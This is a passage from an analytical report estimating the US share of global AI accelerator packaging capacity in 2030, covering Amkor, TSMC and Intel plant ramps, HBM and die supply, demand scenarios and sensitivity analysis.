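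HBM supply could limit demand for packaging to about the central estimate. According to Epoch AI, the industry used about $32 billion of HBM with roughly 600,000 packaging wafers in 2025, or about $53,000 per wafer. Futurum expects the HBM market to reach $198 billion in 2030. At the 2025 ratio, this would be enough for 3.7 million wafers, or 37 million accelerators of 5.5 reticles. It would cover fewer if memory prices rise or designers put more memory beside each processor. DIGITIMES's *CSP巨擘搶完2027記憶體LTA產能 AI動能再鎖定至2028* (2026) reported in June that memory suppliers expected the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026, and that cloud companies had already taken all the supply available under long-term contracts for 2027.

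Investment could also fall. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth will depend more on lenders and outside investors, who are still willing to pay. Broadcom has joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. That would power about 12 million accelerators at 1,700 watts each. But demand financed this way could fall quickly if AI companies earned less than their lenders expected. In Futurum's pessimistic case, buyers question their returns, power and packaging run short, and the chip market in 2030 is 38% smaller than in its base case.

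Better chips have an uncertain effect on demand for packages. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, because newer chips also have faster memory and links. A customer with a fixed amount of work would need fewer packages as chips improve. But so far, customers have responded to cheaper computing by using much more of it. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in the third quarter even as each chip became more powerful.

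### Demand compared with packaging capacity

The average of the three estimates (27, 37 and 51 million) is 38 million. Power and finance are reasons to choose a lower figure, but forecasts have repeatedly been too low. In mid-2025, for example, DIGITIMES expected growth in Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments to slow in 2026, while Morgan Stanley's later table shows Nvidia's CoWoS wafers doubling. A central estimate of 40 million gives these considerations about equal weight.

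| Demand in 2030 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators of 5.5 reticles | 20 million | 40 million | 65 million |
| Packaging capacity needed (wpm) | 200,000 | 400,000 | 650,000 |
| What would have to happen | Spending stalls near its 2027 level | Growth slows to about 22% a year after 2027 | The highest 2027 forecast proves right and growth slows gradually |

The central estimate of world capacity, including the US plants, is about 430,000 wafers per month, enough for 43 million accelerators. Projected demand is slightly lower, but the gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Demand would exceed capacity if it grew by more than about 25% a year after 2027, and even 25% would be a sharp slowdown from recent growth.

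Demand and capacity are also linked, because TSMC can order fewer machines if demand weakens and more if the shortage continues. World capacity is the better base for calculating the US share, since the estimates for individual plants are in the same unit. The two totals are so close that using demand instead would raise the share by less than a tenth.

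## What could hold US output below planned capacity?

The main limit on US output through 2030 will probably be the time new packaging plants need to install equipment, train staff and win customers' approval. Judging by earlier plants, a US packaging plant should reach about half its design capacity a year after opening and full capacity after about three years. Shortages of processor dies, HBM or substrates could reduce output further, but US plants can import all three.

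### How fast comparable plants have filled

| Plant | Announced or bought | Construction | First tools | First volume output | Near full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC AP8, Tainan | August 2024 | Conversion | April 2025 | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
| TSMC Chiayi, phase 2 | 2024 | From May 2024 | Late 2025 | 2026 | Unknown |
| Intel Fab 9, New Mexico | May 2021 | Conversion | Unknown | January 2024 | Unknown |
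| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2020 | From April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 | Late 2026 at the earliest |

AP8 filled fastest. TSMC bought the former display factory partly to avoid a slow environmental assessment and only had to alter the interior, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024). TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cites supply-chain sources who estimated that the floor area would support 40,000 to 50,000 wafers per month and expected small-scale production by the end of 2025. If the plant passes 40,000 wafers per month in late 2026, as DIGITIMES expects, it will have reached at least 80% of its estimated capacity within about a year of starting production.

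Phase 2 of TSMC's Chiayi site in Taiwan, built from bare ground, took about two years from the start of construction to production. It overtook phase 1, which was delayed when builders found archaeological remains, TrendForce reported. Phase 2 packages phone chips for Apple using the WMCM process. Investors expect TSMC's total WMCM capacity to grow from about 60,000 wpm at the end of 2026 to more than 120,000 in 2027, according to DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly expands WMCM packaging for Apple*. Some of that capacity may be at other sites, but TSMC can equip packaging buildings quickly in Taiwan when a large customer is waiting.

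Intel's Fab 9 took two years and eight months from announcement to opening, even though the building already existed. Without a capacity figure, we can't tell how quickly its output grew afterwards.

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the best guide to local conditions, although making chips is harder than packaging them. TSMC began installing tools there in December 2022 and expected to start production in early 2024, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*. Volume production began in late 2024. Hawkins (2024), in *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan’s in win for U.S. push*, attributes the delay to a shortage of skilled workers to install the equipment.

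The fab then took longer to fill than the press had expected. AnandTech gave its design capacity as about 30,000 wpm, and 3DTested's *TSMC's Arizona Fab 21 mass produces 4nm chips* relayed a rumour that it started at about 10,000. In February 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Said to Plan 2nm Production in U.S., 1nm Fab in Tainan* reported that it would reach 30,000 by mid-2025. This now looks too early, because TSMC expects its Arizona output to grow 1.8-fold in 2026, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*. A full fab could not grow that much without an extension. If the increase brings it to 30,000 wpm at the end of 2026, it was at about 17,000 a year earlier, or 56% of its design capacity.

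These two cases suggest that a new US packaging plant would reach 50% of design capacity after one year, 80% after two and 100% after three. The one-year figure is close to the Arizona fab's but far below AP8's, because AP8 had experienced engineers and suppliers nearby. The two-year figure is lower than the Arizona fab's because that fab may not be full by the end of 2026. This ramp could still be too fast. TSMC's first American fab, WaferTech in Washington State, took four years to reach normal operations in the 1990s, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025).

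The first phase of Amkor's Arizona plant should open in early 2028 with a design capacity of 25,000 wafers per month. On this ramp, it would reach 12,500 in early 2029, 20,000 in early 2030 and almost 25,000 by December 2030. The central estimate for Amkor uses the December 2030 figure.

The second phase's output at the end of 2030 depends on exactly when it opens, because Amkor's schedule gives it only three to six months of operation by then. If output rose steadily towards 50% of the eventual 45,000 wpm over the first year, it would reach between 5,600 and 11,000 wpm by the end of 2030. The central estimate of 5,000 wpm is slightly lower, which seems right because plants usually spend their first months on small trial batches.

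If TSMC's own packaging plant in Phoenix opens in the first half of 2029, it could have enough time to reach 65–80% of design capacity. The central estimate of 10,000 wpm therefore implies a plant designed for about 12,500 to 15,000 wpm.

### Tools, workers and costs

Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, so Amkor has to order the first ones between about September and December 2026 to have them when the building is ready in mid-2027. It can order the rest later. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) reports that a chip plant can need up to a year after its tools are installed to qualify the lines and raise production.

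Amkor has allowed less time than that, with six to nine months between finishing the building and starting production. TSMC's AP8 plant in Taiwan needed about eight months from its first tools to its first output, so Amkor is planning to match that pace with a new workforce. If Amkor starts production a year late, phase 1 would reach about 20,000 wpm in December 2030 under the assumed ramp, instead of 25,000. A two-year delay, as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab needed between tools and volume production, would leave it at about 12,500 wpm.

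TSMC's experience also shows that companies get faster at opening fabs. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) planned to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2026. The date had slipped to 2028 by the time of the federal award, according to NIST, but TSMC now aims for the second half of 2027. The fab was due to receive its first tools in the fourth quarter of 2026, Chen reported, so TSMC is allowing about a year between first tools and production, compared with two years at the first fab. Construction times in the United States have fallen from about three years to between one and a half and two, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026).

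That improvement depends partly on people from Taiwan. TrendForce's sources said TSMC planned to send more staff to speed up work on cleanrooms and other building systems. Permits also cause delays. Patel and colleagues found that they take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan.

Hiring could be harder for Amkor because it has to staff its plant in the same metropolitan area as TSMC. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Amkor's full campus would need about as many, and TSMC is also hiring for new fabs and its own packaging plant. Amkor can bring engineers from Korea and Taiwan, but its plants there are expanding too.

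TSMC reported early yields at its first Arizona fab about four percentage points higher than at similar fabs in Taiwan, but this is only mildly reassuring. Patel and colleagues point out that the process had already run in Taiwan for more than two years and that most of the early Arizona chips measured about 100 square millimetres. The Nvidia processors that TSMC was making in Tainan were almost eight times as large, and large dies are much more likely to contain a defect. High yields on small dies are therefore weak evidence of how well several large ones can be packaged with HBM.

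Higher costs should not stop customers from using US plants for accelerators. CoWoS work on an accelerator is priced at $900 to $1,000 in Taiwan. If it cost 50% more in Arizona, it would add about $475 per accelerator, or roughly 1% of the average selling price of $44,000. A cost gap of roughly this size is plausible, because profit margins at WaferTech, TSMC's US fab, were 20–25% lower than at its Taiwanese fabs on the same products.

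Low yield could cost customers even more. If packaging makes up 15% of component costs, the components of one accelerator cost about $6,300. A 90% yield would then add about $570 to the component cost of each working accelerator, compared with a 98% yield. Customers will probably accept that extra cost only while packaging is scarce.

Arizona also has fewer suppliers to help when something breaks. In the third quarter of 2025, a power failure at a gas supplier stopped production at TSMC's Arizona fab for several hours and ruined thousands of wafers, according to DIGITIMES. The fab's quarterly profit fell by 99%. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on an outside company, Linde, in Arizona. Packaging plants use fewer process gases than fabs, but they depend just as much on specialised materials and repair staff.

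### Can Arizona's fabs supply enough processor dies?

A plant cannot finish more accelerators than its scarcest input allows:

accelerators = the smallest of (packaging capacity, dies ÷ dies per package, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package, substrates)

Extra supply of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. A plant with enough dies for 3 million accelerators but enough HBM for only 1 million can finish only 1 million.

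By the end of 2030, TSMC's Arizona fabs will probably make enough dies for about 4 million accelerators a year. This assumes that each 5.5-reticle package holds three large dies and that each processor wafer yields 44 good dies.

| Fab | Process | Capacity in December 2030 (wpm) | Share used for accelerators | Packaging wafers it could fill (wpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | 30,000 | 20% | 8,800 |
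| Second | 3 nm | 25,000 | 50% | 18,300 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16 | 15,000 | 33% | 7,300 |
| Total | | 70,000 | 34% | 34,500 |

The shares are guesses, but some evidence supports a low figure for the first fab. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. If each chip is 100 square millimetres and the yield is 90%, they would take about 14,500 wafers a month, half of the fab's design capacity. Chips for watches are smaller, so Apple may need fewer wafers. AMD also uses the fab, and most accelerators sold in 2030 will need processes newer than 4 nm.

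The second fab should be full by December 2030, three years after it opens. The third will probably have been open for only one or two years, and accelerators will have to share it with other products. AMD, for example, plans to make server CPUs on the 2 nm process in Phoenix. The fourth fab was still in site preparation in July 2026, so the table doesn't include it.

Some reports imply far more leading-edge capacity. In March 2026, TrendForce relayed a forecast that the United States would have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below by 2030. The City of Phoenix gives the same percentage but ties it to the completion of all the announced fabs, with no date. The undated version is more believable. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC will have 2 nm capacity of about 90,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026, and TSMC plans to increase it by 70% a year until 2028. The total would then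 be about 260,000 wafers per month, and 30% of that would fill about three Arizona fabs, but only one is likely to be making 2 nm chips in volume by 2030.

The number of packaging wafers Arizona's fabs can fill depends as much on dies per package as on the fabs' output. They could fill about 52,000 a month with two large dies per package, but only about 26,000 with four. Amkor and TSMC together are likely to have about 20,000 wpm of packaging capacity for accelerators in Arizona, so local dies should be sufficient in either case. A shortage becomes possible if the second fab ramps up slowly or Apple takes more of its output. If that fab ran 20,000 wpm, with a third for accelerators, and the other two fabs supplied no accelerator dies, Arizona could fill fewer than 10,000 packaging wafers a month.

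#### Why Arizona's wafers go to Taiwan

For now, Arizona's fabs make dies that no nearby plant can package. The first chips that TSMC made there for Apple, Nvidia and AMD went to Taiwan for packaging, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nd Arizona Fab Reportedly to Install 3nm Gear in 3Q26* (2025). In April 2026, Nellis and Cherney found that many Arizona chips still had to be sent to Taiwan. According to I-Connect007, these include the dies for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, since all of TSMC's CoWoS plants are in Taiwan, but some simpler Nvidia products don't need CoWoS.

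The trips show that a fab's location does little to limit where its dies can be packaged. Wafers are light and extremely valuable, so flying them in either direction costs little compared with their price. Arizona's packaging plants could use Taiwanese dies if the local fabs fell short. Nvidia can also keep sending Arizona wafers to Taiwan for packaging if Amkor's yield is poor or its lines are full of phone chips.

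### HBM will still come mainly from Korea

SK hynix's Indiana plant will be the first to produce HBM in the United States, but it will start too late and be too small to supply most US accelerators by 2030. The company broke ground on 27 August 2026. It expects to open the cleanroom by October 2028 and start volume production in the second half of 2029, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion packaging facility in Indiana* (2026). That is a year later than the start date in its federal award.

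Chen (2026) emphasises in *SK Hynix breaks ground on US$4 billion Indiana plant* that the plant will package memory made elsewhere. SK hynix will make the DRAM wafers in Korea and ship them to Indiana, where about 1,000 workers will stack, package and test the chips. In *SK하이닉스, 美서 HBM 첫 생산…인디애나팹 2029년 가동*, Kwon (2026) puts the plant's capacity at several hundred thousand DRAM wafers a year and reports that it will make HBM4E, the generation after the one SK hynix now sells.

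A wafer holds about 520 memory dies of 11 × 11 mm. If two-thirds of them end up in working stacks of 16, one wafer yields about 22 stacks. A plant that processed 300,000 wafers a year would make roughly 6.6 million stacks, enough for 550,000 to 800,000 accelerators with eight to twelve stacks each. In December 2030 the plant will have been open for only 12 to 18 months, so it will probably be making enough stacks for 300,000 to 500,000 accelerators a year.

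Micron is the company most likely to make HBM from American DRAM, but the timing of its US packaging is unclear, so the safest assumption is that it will supply no US-packaged HBM by 2030. Most of the HBM in US-packaged accelerators will therefore be stacked in Asia, and even the HBM stacked in Indiana will contain DRAM made in Korea.

Substrates will come almost entirely from Asia as well, because TSMC's listed suppliers are Japanese and Taiwanese and the federally funded US projects are still developing new materials. A shortage would hurt Intel most, since EMIB demands more of the substrate than CoWoS does. Substrates are easy to ship, so a shortage would affect US and Taiwanese plants alike, though US plants would wait slightly longer for replacements.

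### Which limit matters first?

| Input | US supply at the end of 2030, in accelerators per year | Main source of imports |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging capacity | About 2.75 million | None |
| Processor dies | About 4 million | Taiwan |
| HBM stacks | 0.3–0.5 million | Korea |
| Substrates | Little or none | Japan and Taiwan |

If imports continue, packaging capacity will limit output first. It is the only input the plants cannot buy abroad, and the central estimates of packaging capacity at Amkor, TSMC and Intel add up to less than Arizona's supply of dies. However many packaging lines it had, the United States could finish at most about half a million accelerators a year without imported HBM, and almost none without imported substrates.

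A worldwide shortage of HBM is more likely than a halt in imports, and it could hurt US plants more than Taiwanese ones. Customers usually buy the memory themselves and decide which packaging plant receives it. When memory is short, they will prefer the plants with the highest yields, which in 2030 will probably still be TSMC's in Taiwan. Prepaid contracts would partly protect Amkor.

Packaging lines can be underused even during a shortage. Chen and Chen described reports in August 2025 that TSMC's CoWoS lines were running at only 60% of capacity, which confused suppliers who had been told demand was strong. Epoch AI's estimates for that period were well above 80%, so the reports probably understated utilization. But if the US plants ran at 60% instead of the 85% assumed in the conversion to accelerators, their output would fall by 29%, to just under 2 million accelerators a year.

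### What could raise output?

A tariff on accelerators packaged abroad would quickly change what the US plants make. At 5%, it would add $2,200 to the price of a $44,000 accelerator, more than twice the reported price of CoWoS. Customers would have a strong reason to move accelerators into US plants and phone chips out. The effect would depend on how customs officials treat a package with dies from Arizona and memory from Korea. It would be much weaker if the tariff were based on where the dies were made.

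A tariff would do less to create new plants in time. Construction takes one and a half to two years, and installing and qualifying tools takes up to another year, so a company would have to start a new building by mid-2028 to produce anything by the end of 2030. Equipping an existing building takes much less time, so Amkor, TSMC or Intel could decide to add lines as late as 2029. The most likely places for these lines are Intel's existing buildings in New Mexico and the first part of Amkor's second phase.

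Government pressure has already led TSMC to expand its plans. The U.S. Department of Commerce attributes TSMC's extra $100 billion investment in Arizona to a January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan. The deal also provides for $250 billion of additional investment to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to the United States. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, cited customer demand as well as government support, according to ChinaTechNews' *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026). Before the July announcement, DIGITIMES had reported that TSMC might build three or four packaging plants in Arizona instead of two. The extra plants would probably open after 2030, but more suppliers and trained workers could help the first plant reach full capacity sooner.

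Customers can pay to speed up US production. Prepayments from Nvidia and others let Amkor order tools before its plant earns revenue, and an accelerator company could pay TSMC to send bonders to Phoenix that would otherwise go to Chiayi. Redirecting them would raise US output but not world supply, and the customer might have to wait longer for its accelerators while the new lines were being qualified.

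## What share of the world's AI accelerators could be packaged in the US in 2030?

US plants will probably have about 6% of the world's packaging capacity for AI accelerators in December 2030, with a plausible range of 3% to 11%. Plants with a CHIPS award that the Commerce Department made specifically for them will have about 4%. All US plants together will package about 2.3 million accelerators during 2030.

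### A quick check

The simplest way to estimate the share is to divide Amkor's planned capacity in Arizona by the sum of that capacity and the 260,000 wafers per month (wpm) of CoWoS capacity that TSMC reportedly plans. The table shows the resulting shares.

| Amkor's capacity (wpm) | What it describes | Share beside 260,000 wpm | Share beside 405,000 wpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,500 | The plant in the federal award | 5% | 3% |
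| 25,000 | Phase 1 as now planned | 9% | 6% |
| 70,000 | Both phases at full size | 21% | 15% |

AsiaAI.FYI and other outlets gave the figure of 260,000 as TSMC's capacity in 2028, not 2030. It leaves out Intel and the contract packagers, and it seems to include TSMC's plants in Arizona. The last column therefore uses 405,000 wpm, the central estimate of the capacity that all plants outside the United States could use for accelerators in December 2030.

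The Amkor figures are also flawed, and the 5% share they give is close to the full estimate mostly by luck, because the errors partly cancel. The 14,500 wafers per month in NIST's award summary is for a smaller plant than the one Amkor is building, and it leaves out TSMC and Intel, so it understates US capacity. But many of those wafers would carry phone chips, so counting them all overstates the capacity for AI accelerators.

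Amkor's chief executive gave a more recent figure of 25,000 wafers per month for phase 1, but counting all of that as accelerator capacity would overstate it. If half the lines package accelerators, phase 1 alone would have about 3% of the world total.

The 21% figure is the most misleading, because it compares a campus that will probably not be full until about 2033 with TSMC's capacity in 2028. Even the 70,000 wpm is only an extrapolation from floor area. MarketBeat reported that Amkor's financial targets for 2030, presented in May 2026, did not include a second Arizona plant. Amkor has since committed to building one, but it is unlikely to contribute much in 2030.

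### Adding up the plants

A better estimate works through each plant with the same formula:

accelerators per year = design capacity × share of the ramp reached × share of lines used for accelerators × packages per wafer × yield × utilisation × 12

With ten packages per wafer, 98% yield and 85% utilisation, each wafer per month of accelerator capacity produces about 100 accelerators a year. The table applies this rate to the central estimates for December 2030.

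| Plant | Design capacity (wpm) | Ramp reached | Used for accelerators | Accelerator capacity (wpm) | Accelerators per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, phase 1 | 25,000 | 100% | 50% | 12,500 | 1.25 million |
| Amkor, phase 2 | 45,000 | 11% | 50% | 2,500 | 0.25 million |
| TSMC, Arizona | 13,300 | 75% | 100% | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Overlap between Amkor and TSMC | | | | −5,000 | −0.5 million |
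| Intel, New Mexico | Estimated in packages | | | 7,500 (equivalent) | 0.75 million |
| Total | | | | 27,500 | 2.75 million |

The subtraction accounts for Amkor capacity used to finish modules from TSMC's Phoenix plant. It assumes half of those modules displace accelerators that Amkor would otherwise package itself.

Adding the 27,500 wpm to the 405,000 wpm abroad gives a world total of 432,500 wpm, and a US share of 6.4%.

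This calculation uses TSMC's yield of 98% for every plant in the world. If the American lines reached only 90%, the US share would fall to 5.9%.

The number of packages per wafer affects US output much more than the US share. 黃 (2026) estimates in *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* that only about 45% of a CoWoS wafer's area is usable, whereas ten packages of 5.5 reticles would take up about 67%. At 45%, a wafer would hold six or seven packages instead of ten, and US output would drop from 2.75 million to about 2.1 million. Taiwan's output would drop too, but the US share would rise slightly, to 6.9%, because Intel doesn't cut its packages from round wafers and so wouldn't be affected.

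### Low, central and high cases

The next table combines the low, central and high estimates for each plant. Capacity outside the United States stays at its central estimate, so the columns differ only because of the US plants. Shares of demand are based on the central projection of 40 million accelerators in 2030.

| | Federal support | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output during 2030 | Narrow | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | 3.0 million |
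| | Wide | 0.5 million | 2.3 million | 5.0 million |
| Share of world capacity during 2030 | Narrow | 1.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| | Wide | 1.2% | 5.7% | 11.5% |
| Share of world demand in 2030 | Narrow | 1.0% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| | Wide | 1.2% | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| Annual run rate in December 2030 | Narrow | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | 3.1 million |
| | Wide | 0.5 million | 2.75 million | 6.3 million |
| Share of world capacity in December 2030 | Narrow | 1.0% | 3.7% | 6.6% |
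| | Wide | 1.2% | 6.4% | 13.4% |

The narrow rows include Amkor's first phase and Intel's New Mexico plant. The wide rows add Amkor's second phase and TSMC's packaging plant. If TSMC does the chip-on-wafer step and Amkor finishes the module, the accelerator is counted at TSMC's plant and appears only in the wide rows. Including every accelerator that passes through a plant in the narrow rows at any stage would raise the narrow run rate in the central case from 1.6 million to 2 million.

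In the wide sense, the December run rate is well above the year's average because TSMC's plant and Amkor's second phase will still be adding equipment. In the narrow sense, the two are almost the same because Intel's plant has been open since 2024 and Amkor's first phase should be nearly full for most of the year.

The low and high columns assume that every US plant does badly or that every one does well, which is unlikely. If the errors in the three companies' estimates are independent, they can be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a run rate of 1.4 to 4.8 million accelerators a year, or 3% to 11% of world capacity. Including the uncertainty about capacity abroad in the same way hardly changes the range. But a worldwide shortage of HBM or a fall in AI spending would hurt all three companies at once, so the errors aren't fully independent and the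 true range may be somewhat wider.

The US share of demand is harder to estimate than its share of capacity because output also depends on demand. If demand reached the high projection of 65 million accelerators, US output of 2.3 million would meet 3.5% of it. If demand were 20 million, the same output would meet almost 12%, but the US plants would probably make fewer than 2.3 million in such a weak market because customers could turn to TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which would have plenty of spare capacity, known yields and probably lower prices. Contracts that require customers to pay for capacity even if they don't use it would protect Amkor's revenue more than its output.

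### Which assumptions matter most

The table below shows how the 6.4% share in December 2030 changes when one assumption varies and the rest stay at their central values. It ranks the assumptions by how much each one affects the share.

| Assumption | Range tested | US share | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Amkor's lines used for accelerators | 25% to 75% | 4.7% to 8.0% | 3.2 |
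| TSMC's CoWoS capacity outside the US | 450,000 to 250,000 wpm | 5.0% to 7.8% | 2.8 |
| TSMC modules that displace Amkor's own accelerators | All to none | 5.3% to 7.4% | 2.2 |
| Share of Intel's outside packaging done in New Mexico | 10% to 33% | 5.5% to 7.5% | 2.0 |
| Amkor's phase 2 date | No output until 2031, to a third equipped by December 2030 | 5.8% to 7.4% | 1.6 |
| Start of TSMC's Arizona plant | Late 2030 to late 2028 | 5.4% to 6.4% | 1.0 |

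Amkor's product mix is the main uncertainty because it affects the largest plant and very little is known about it. The agreement with Nvidia, which Hsiao describes as covering technologies for "next-generation AI and accelerated computing platforms", suggests that AI accelerators will make up a high share of the plant's output, but the unit count in the federal award suggests a low share.

The second assumption concerns how fast TSMC's CoWoS capacity grows. If TSMC stops adding capacity after 2028, the US share rises by almost a quarter, even if Arizona packages no more accelerators. TechInsights' *Why the Advanced Packaging Semiconductor Market No Longer Moves as One* gives some reason to expect slower growth than in the central case. It forecasts that the number of 2.5D GPU packages will grow by 16.7% a year between 2025 and 2030, or slightly more than double, while the central case has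 TSMC's wafer capacity growing almost fivefold. Part of the gap exists because the two figures measure different things. Larger packages need more wafers each, and the GPU figure excludes custom chips such as Google's TPUs, which most analysts expect to grow faster. TechInsights also expects 3D GPU packages to grow by 47.7% a year, and most of those will need CoWoS as well.

Intel's result depends on where it packages its own processors as well as where it sends outside work. Packaging a third of the outside work in New Mexico would take capacity for about 1.25 million packages, but the central estimate leaves room for only 0.8 million after Intel's own processors. Intel would therefore have to move some of those processors to Malaysia or Vietnam. The test also holds Intel's total business constant, so any work added in New Mexico is taken from Penang and world capacity doesn't change.

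Surprisingly, the two construction dates come last, even though companies and reporters pay them so much attention. Amkor's second phase opens so late that even in the good case it would be only a third equipped by December 2030. The central case already assumes TSMC's plant opens in the first half of 2029, and opening a few months earlier would add only a few hundred wafers per month. The plant's size matters far more. At 25,000 wafers per month instead of 10,000, the US share would be 8%.

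### How the share can stall while US capacity grows

The US share stays constant only if US capacity grows at the same rate as capacity abroad. Accelerator packaging capacity abroad will be about 15 times US capacity, and in the central case TSMC alone adds 33,000 wafers per month during 2030, more than the US total. A new US plant raises the US share while equipment is being installed. Once the plant is full, its capacity is fixed, and its share of the world total shrinks as the rest of the world expands.

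If Amkor's second phase takes three years to fill, it will reach its full 45,000 wpm in the second half of 2033, with 20,000 wpm more for accelerators than in December 2030. TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant would add a little more by reaching its design capacity. US accelerator capacity would then be about 49,000 wpm, almost 80% more than three years earlier. The table shows the US share at different rates of growth abroad, assuming no other new US plants.

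| Annual growth outside the US, 2031–2033 | Capacity outside the US at the end of 2033 (wpm) | US share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 405,000 | 10.8% |
| 10% | 539,000 | 8.4% |
| 20% | 700,000 | 6.6% |
| 25% | 791,000 | 5.9% |

If demand grew by about 21% a year after 2030, the US share would be no higher in 2033 than in 2030. Growth that fast is possible, since the demand projection assumes about 22% a year between 2027 and 2030. TSMC's second packaging plant in Phoenix will probably be open by 2033, which would raise the US figures, but nobody outside TSMC knows how large it will be.

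Amkor's first phase and Intel's plant, which make up the narrowly supported share, have 3.7% of world capacity in the central case. If neither grew and capacity abroad rose by only 10% a year, their share would fall to 2.7% by the end of 2033. Federal awards made in 2024 can pay for a fixed amount of capacity, so maintaining the share would require new investment every year as capacity abroad grows.

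The companies building in the United States are also expanding elsewhere. Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, told investors in March that the Arizona plan would allow a portion of manufacturing to be done entirely in the United States, but was not a wholesale move there, MarketBeat reported. He described Amkor's Korean plants, which are also expanding, as a bridge to the US one. Amkor's plants abroad will therefore provide some of the capacity that keeps the US share down.

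### Other published estimates

No industry body, research firm or government agency seems to have published a forecast of the US share of accelerator packaging. The published figures that look most relevant measure all packaging, chip fabrication or suppliers' revenue, and they range from about 3% to 30%.

The lowest figure comes from the consulting firm BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a US trade group. Their *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) found that 3% of all chip assembly, test and packaging took place in the United States, and their forecast for 2032 appears to be about the same. These figures cover everything from cheap power chips to accelerators. More than half of the $95 billion market was conventional packaging, which is labour-intensive and has low margins, so BCG and SIA expected it to stay in lower-cost countries. They also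 expected the share of world capacity in Vietnam, where Amkor and Intel both have plants, to rise from less than 1% to 9%.

Their category of advanced packaging, about 46% of the market, is still much broader than the 2.5D work that accelerators need. They describe assembling several chiplets in one package as a small but growing part of that category. The United States can therefore have 6% of accelerator packaging but only 3% of all packaging, because the new US plants concentrate on expensive products.

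The forecast also dates from May 2024, when Amkor's Arizona project was a $2 billion plant and TSMC had announced no packaging plants in the United States. But BCG and SIA counted on Samsung doing advanced packaging in Texas, which its final federal award no longer includes. An updated forecast would probably give a US share only a little higher, because the same wave of investment has also added capacity in Asia.

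Forecasts for chip fabrication give the United States a far larger share. TrendForce expected it to have more than 20% of advanced chip capacity by 2030 and Taiwan 58%, according to Evertiq (2025). By December the US figure had risen to 28%, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). BCG and SIA had also forecast 28%, but for 2032 and for logic chips made on processes newer than 10 nanometres. The City of Phoenix's figure of about 30% covers only TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below.

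All four figures are for chip fabrication, so using any of them for packaging would overstate the US share by a factor of three to five. They would also overstate the US share of accelerator dies, because only about a third of TSMC's Arizona output is likely to go to accelerators. Those dies could fill about 34,500 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2030, or 8% of the world total. The gap between that 8% and the 6% US share of packaging is a fairer measure of how far US accelerator packaging will lag behind fabrication.

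The closest published estimate is DIGITIMES's *Global data center AI chip packaging market forecast, 2024-2030*, from November 2025. DIGITIMES expects Taiwanese suppliers to have 70% of the market for packaging data-centre AI chips in 2030. It groups suppliers by nationality, while the wafer estimates here group plants by location, so the remaining 30% is not an estimate of the US share. DIGITIMES would count a package that TSMC assembles in Phoenix as Taiwanese and one that Intel assembles in Penang as American.

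The central estimates here give Taiwanese companies about 80% of capacity. Most of the difference from DIGITIMES's 70% probably comes from HBM, because DIGITIMES includes revenue from stacking memory, which goes mainly to Korean companies. It also includes the packaging of server CPUs and network chips.

DIGITIMES expects data-centre packaging revenue to grow from $5.6 billion in 2024 to $53.1 billion in 2030, which is also a useful check on the size of the world market. Forty million accelerators at the reported CoWoS price of $900 to $1,000 each would bring in $36–40 billion, leaving a plausible $13–17 billion for memory stacking and the other chips. But other forecasts are hard to reconcile with this total. The research firm Yole Group expects the whole advanced packaging market, including consumer products, to reach $79.4 billion in 2030, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Advanced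 Packaging Market Set to Reach $79.4 Billion by 2030*. DIGITIMES's figure for data centres alone would be two-thirds of that. Because the totals are so inconsistent, dividing one firm's forecast of US packaging revenue by another firm's forecast of the world market would not give a reliable US share.

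## What would that share be enough for?

US plants will probably have 6% of world capacity in December 2030. That would be enough to package the accelerators for one of today's largest AI data centres in under two months, or to package half to two-thirds of the accelerator dies TSMC makes in Arizona. But it would cover only about 8% of US data-centre purchases and could replace only a small part of Taiwan's output.

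### One large training cluster

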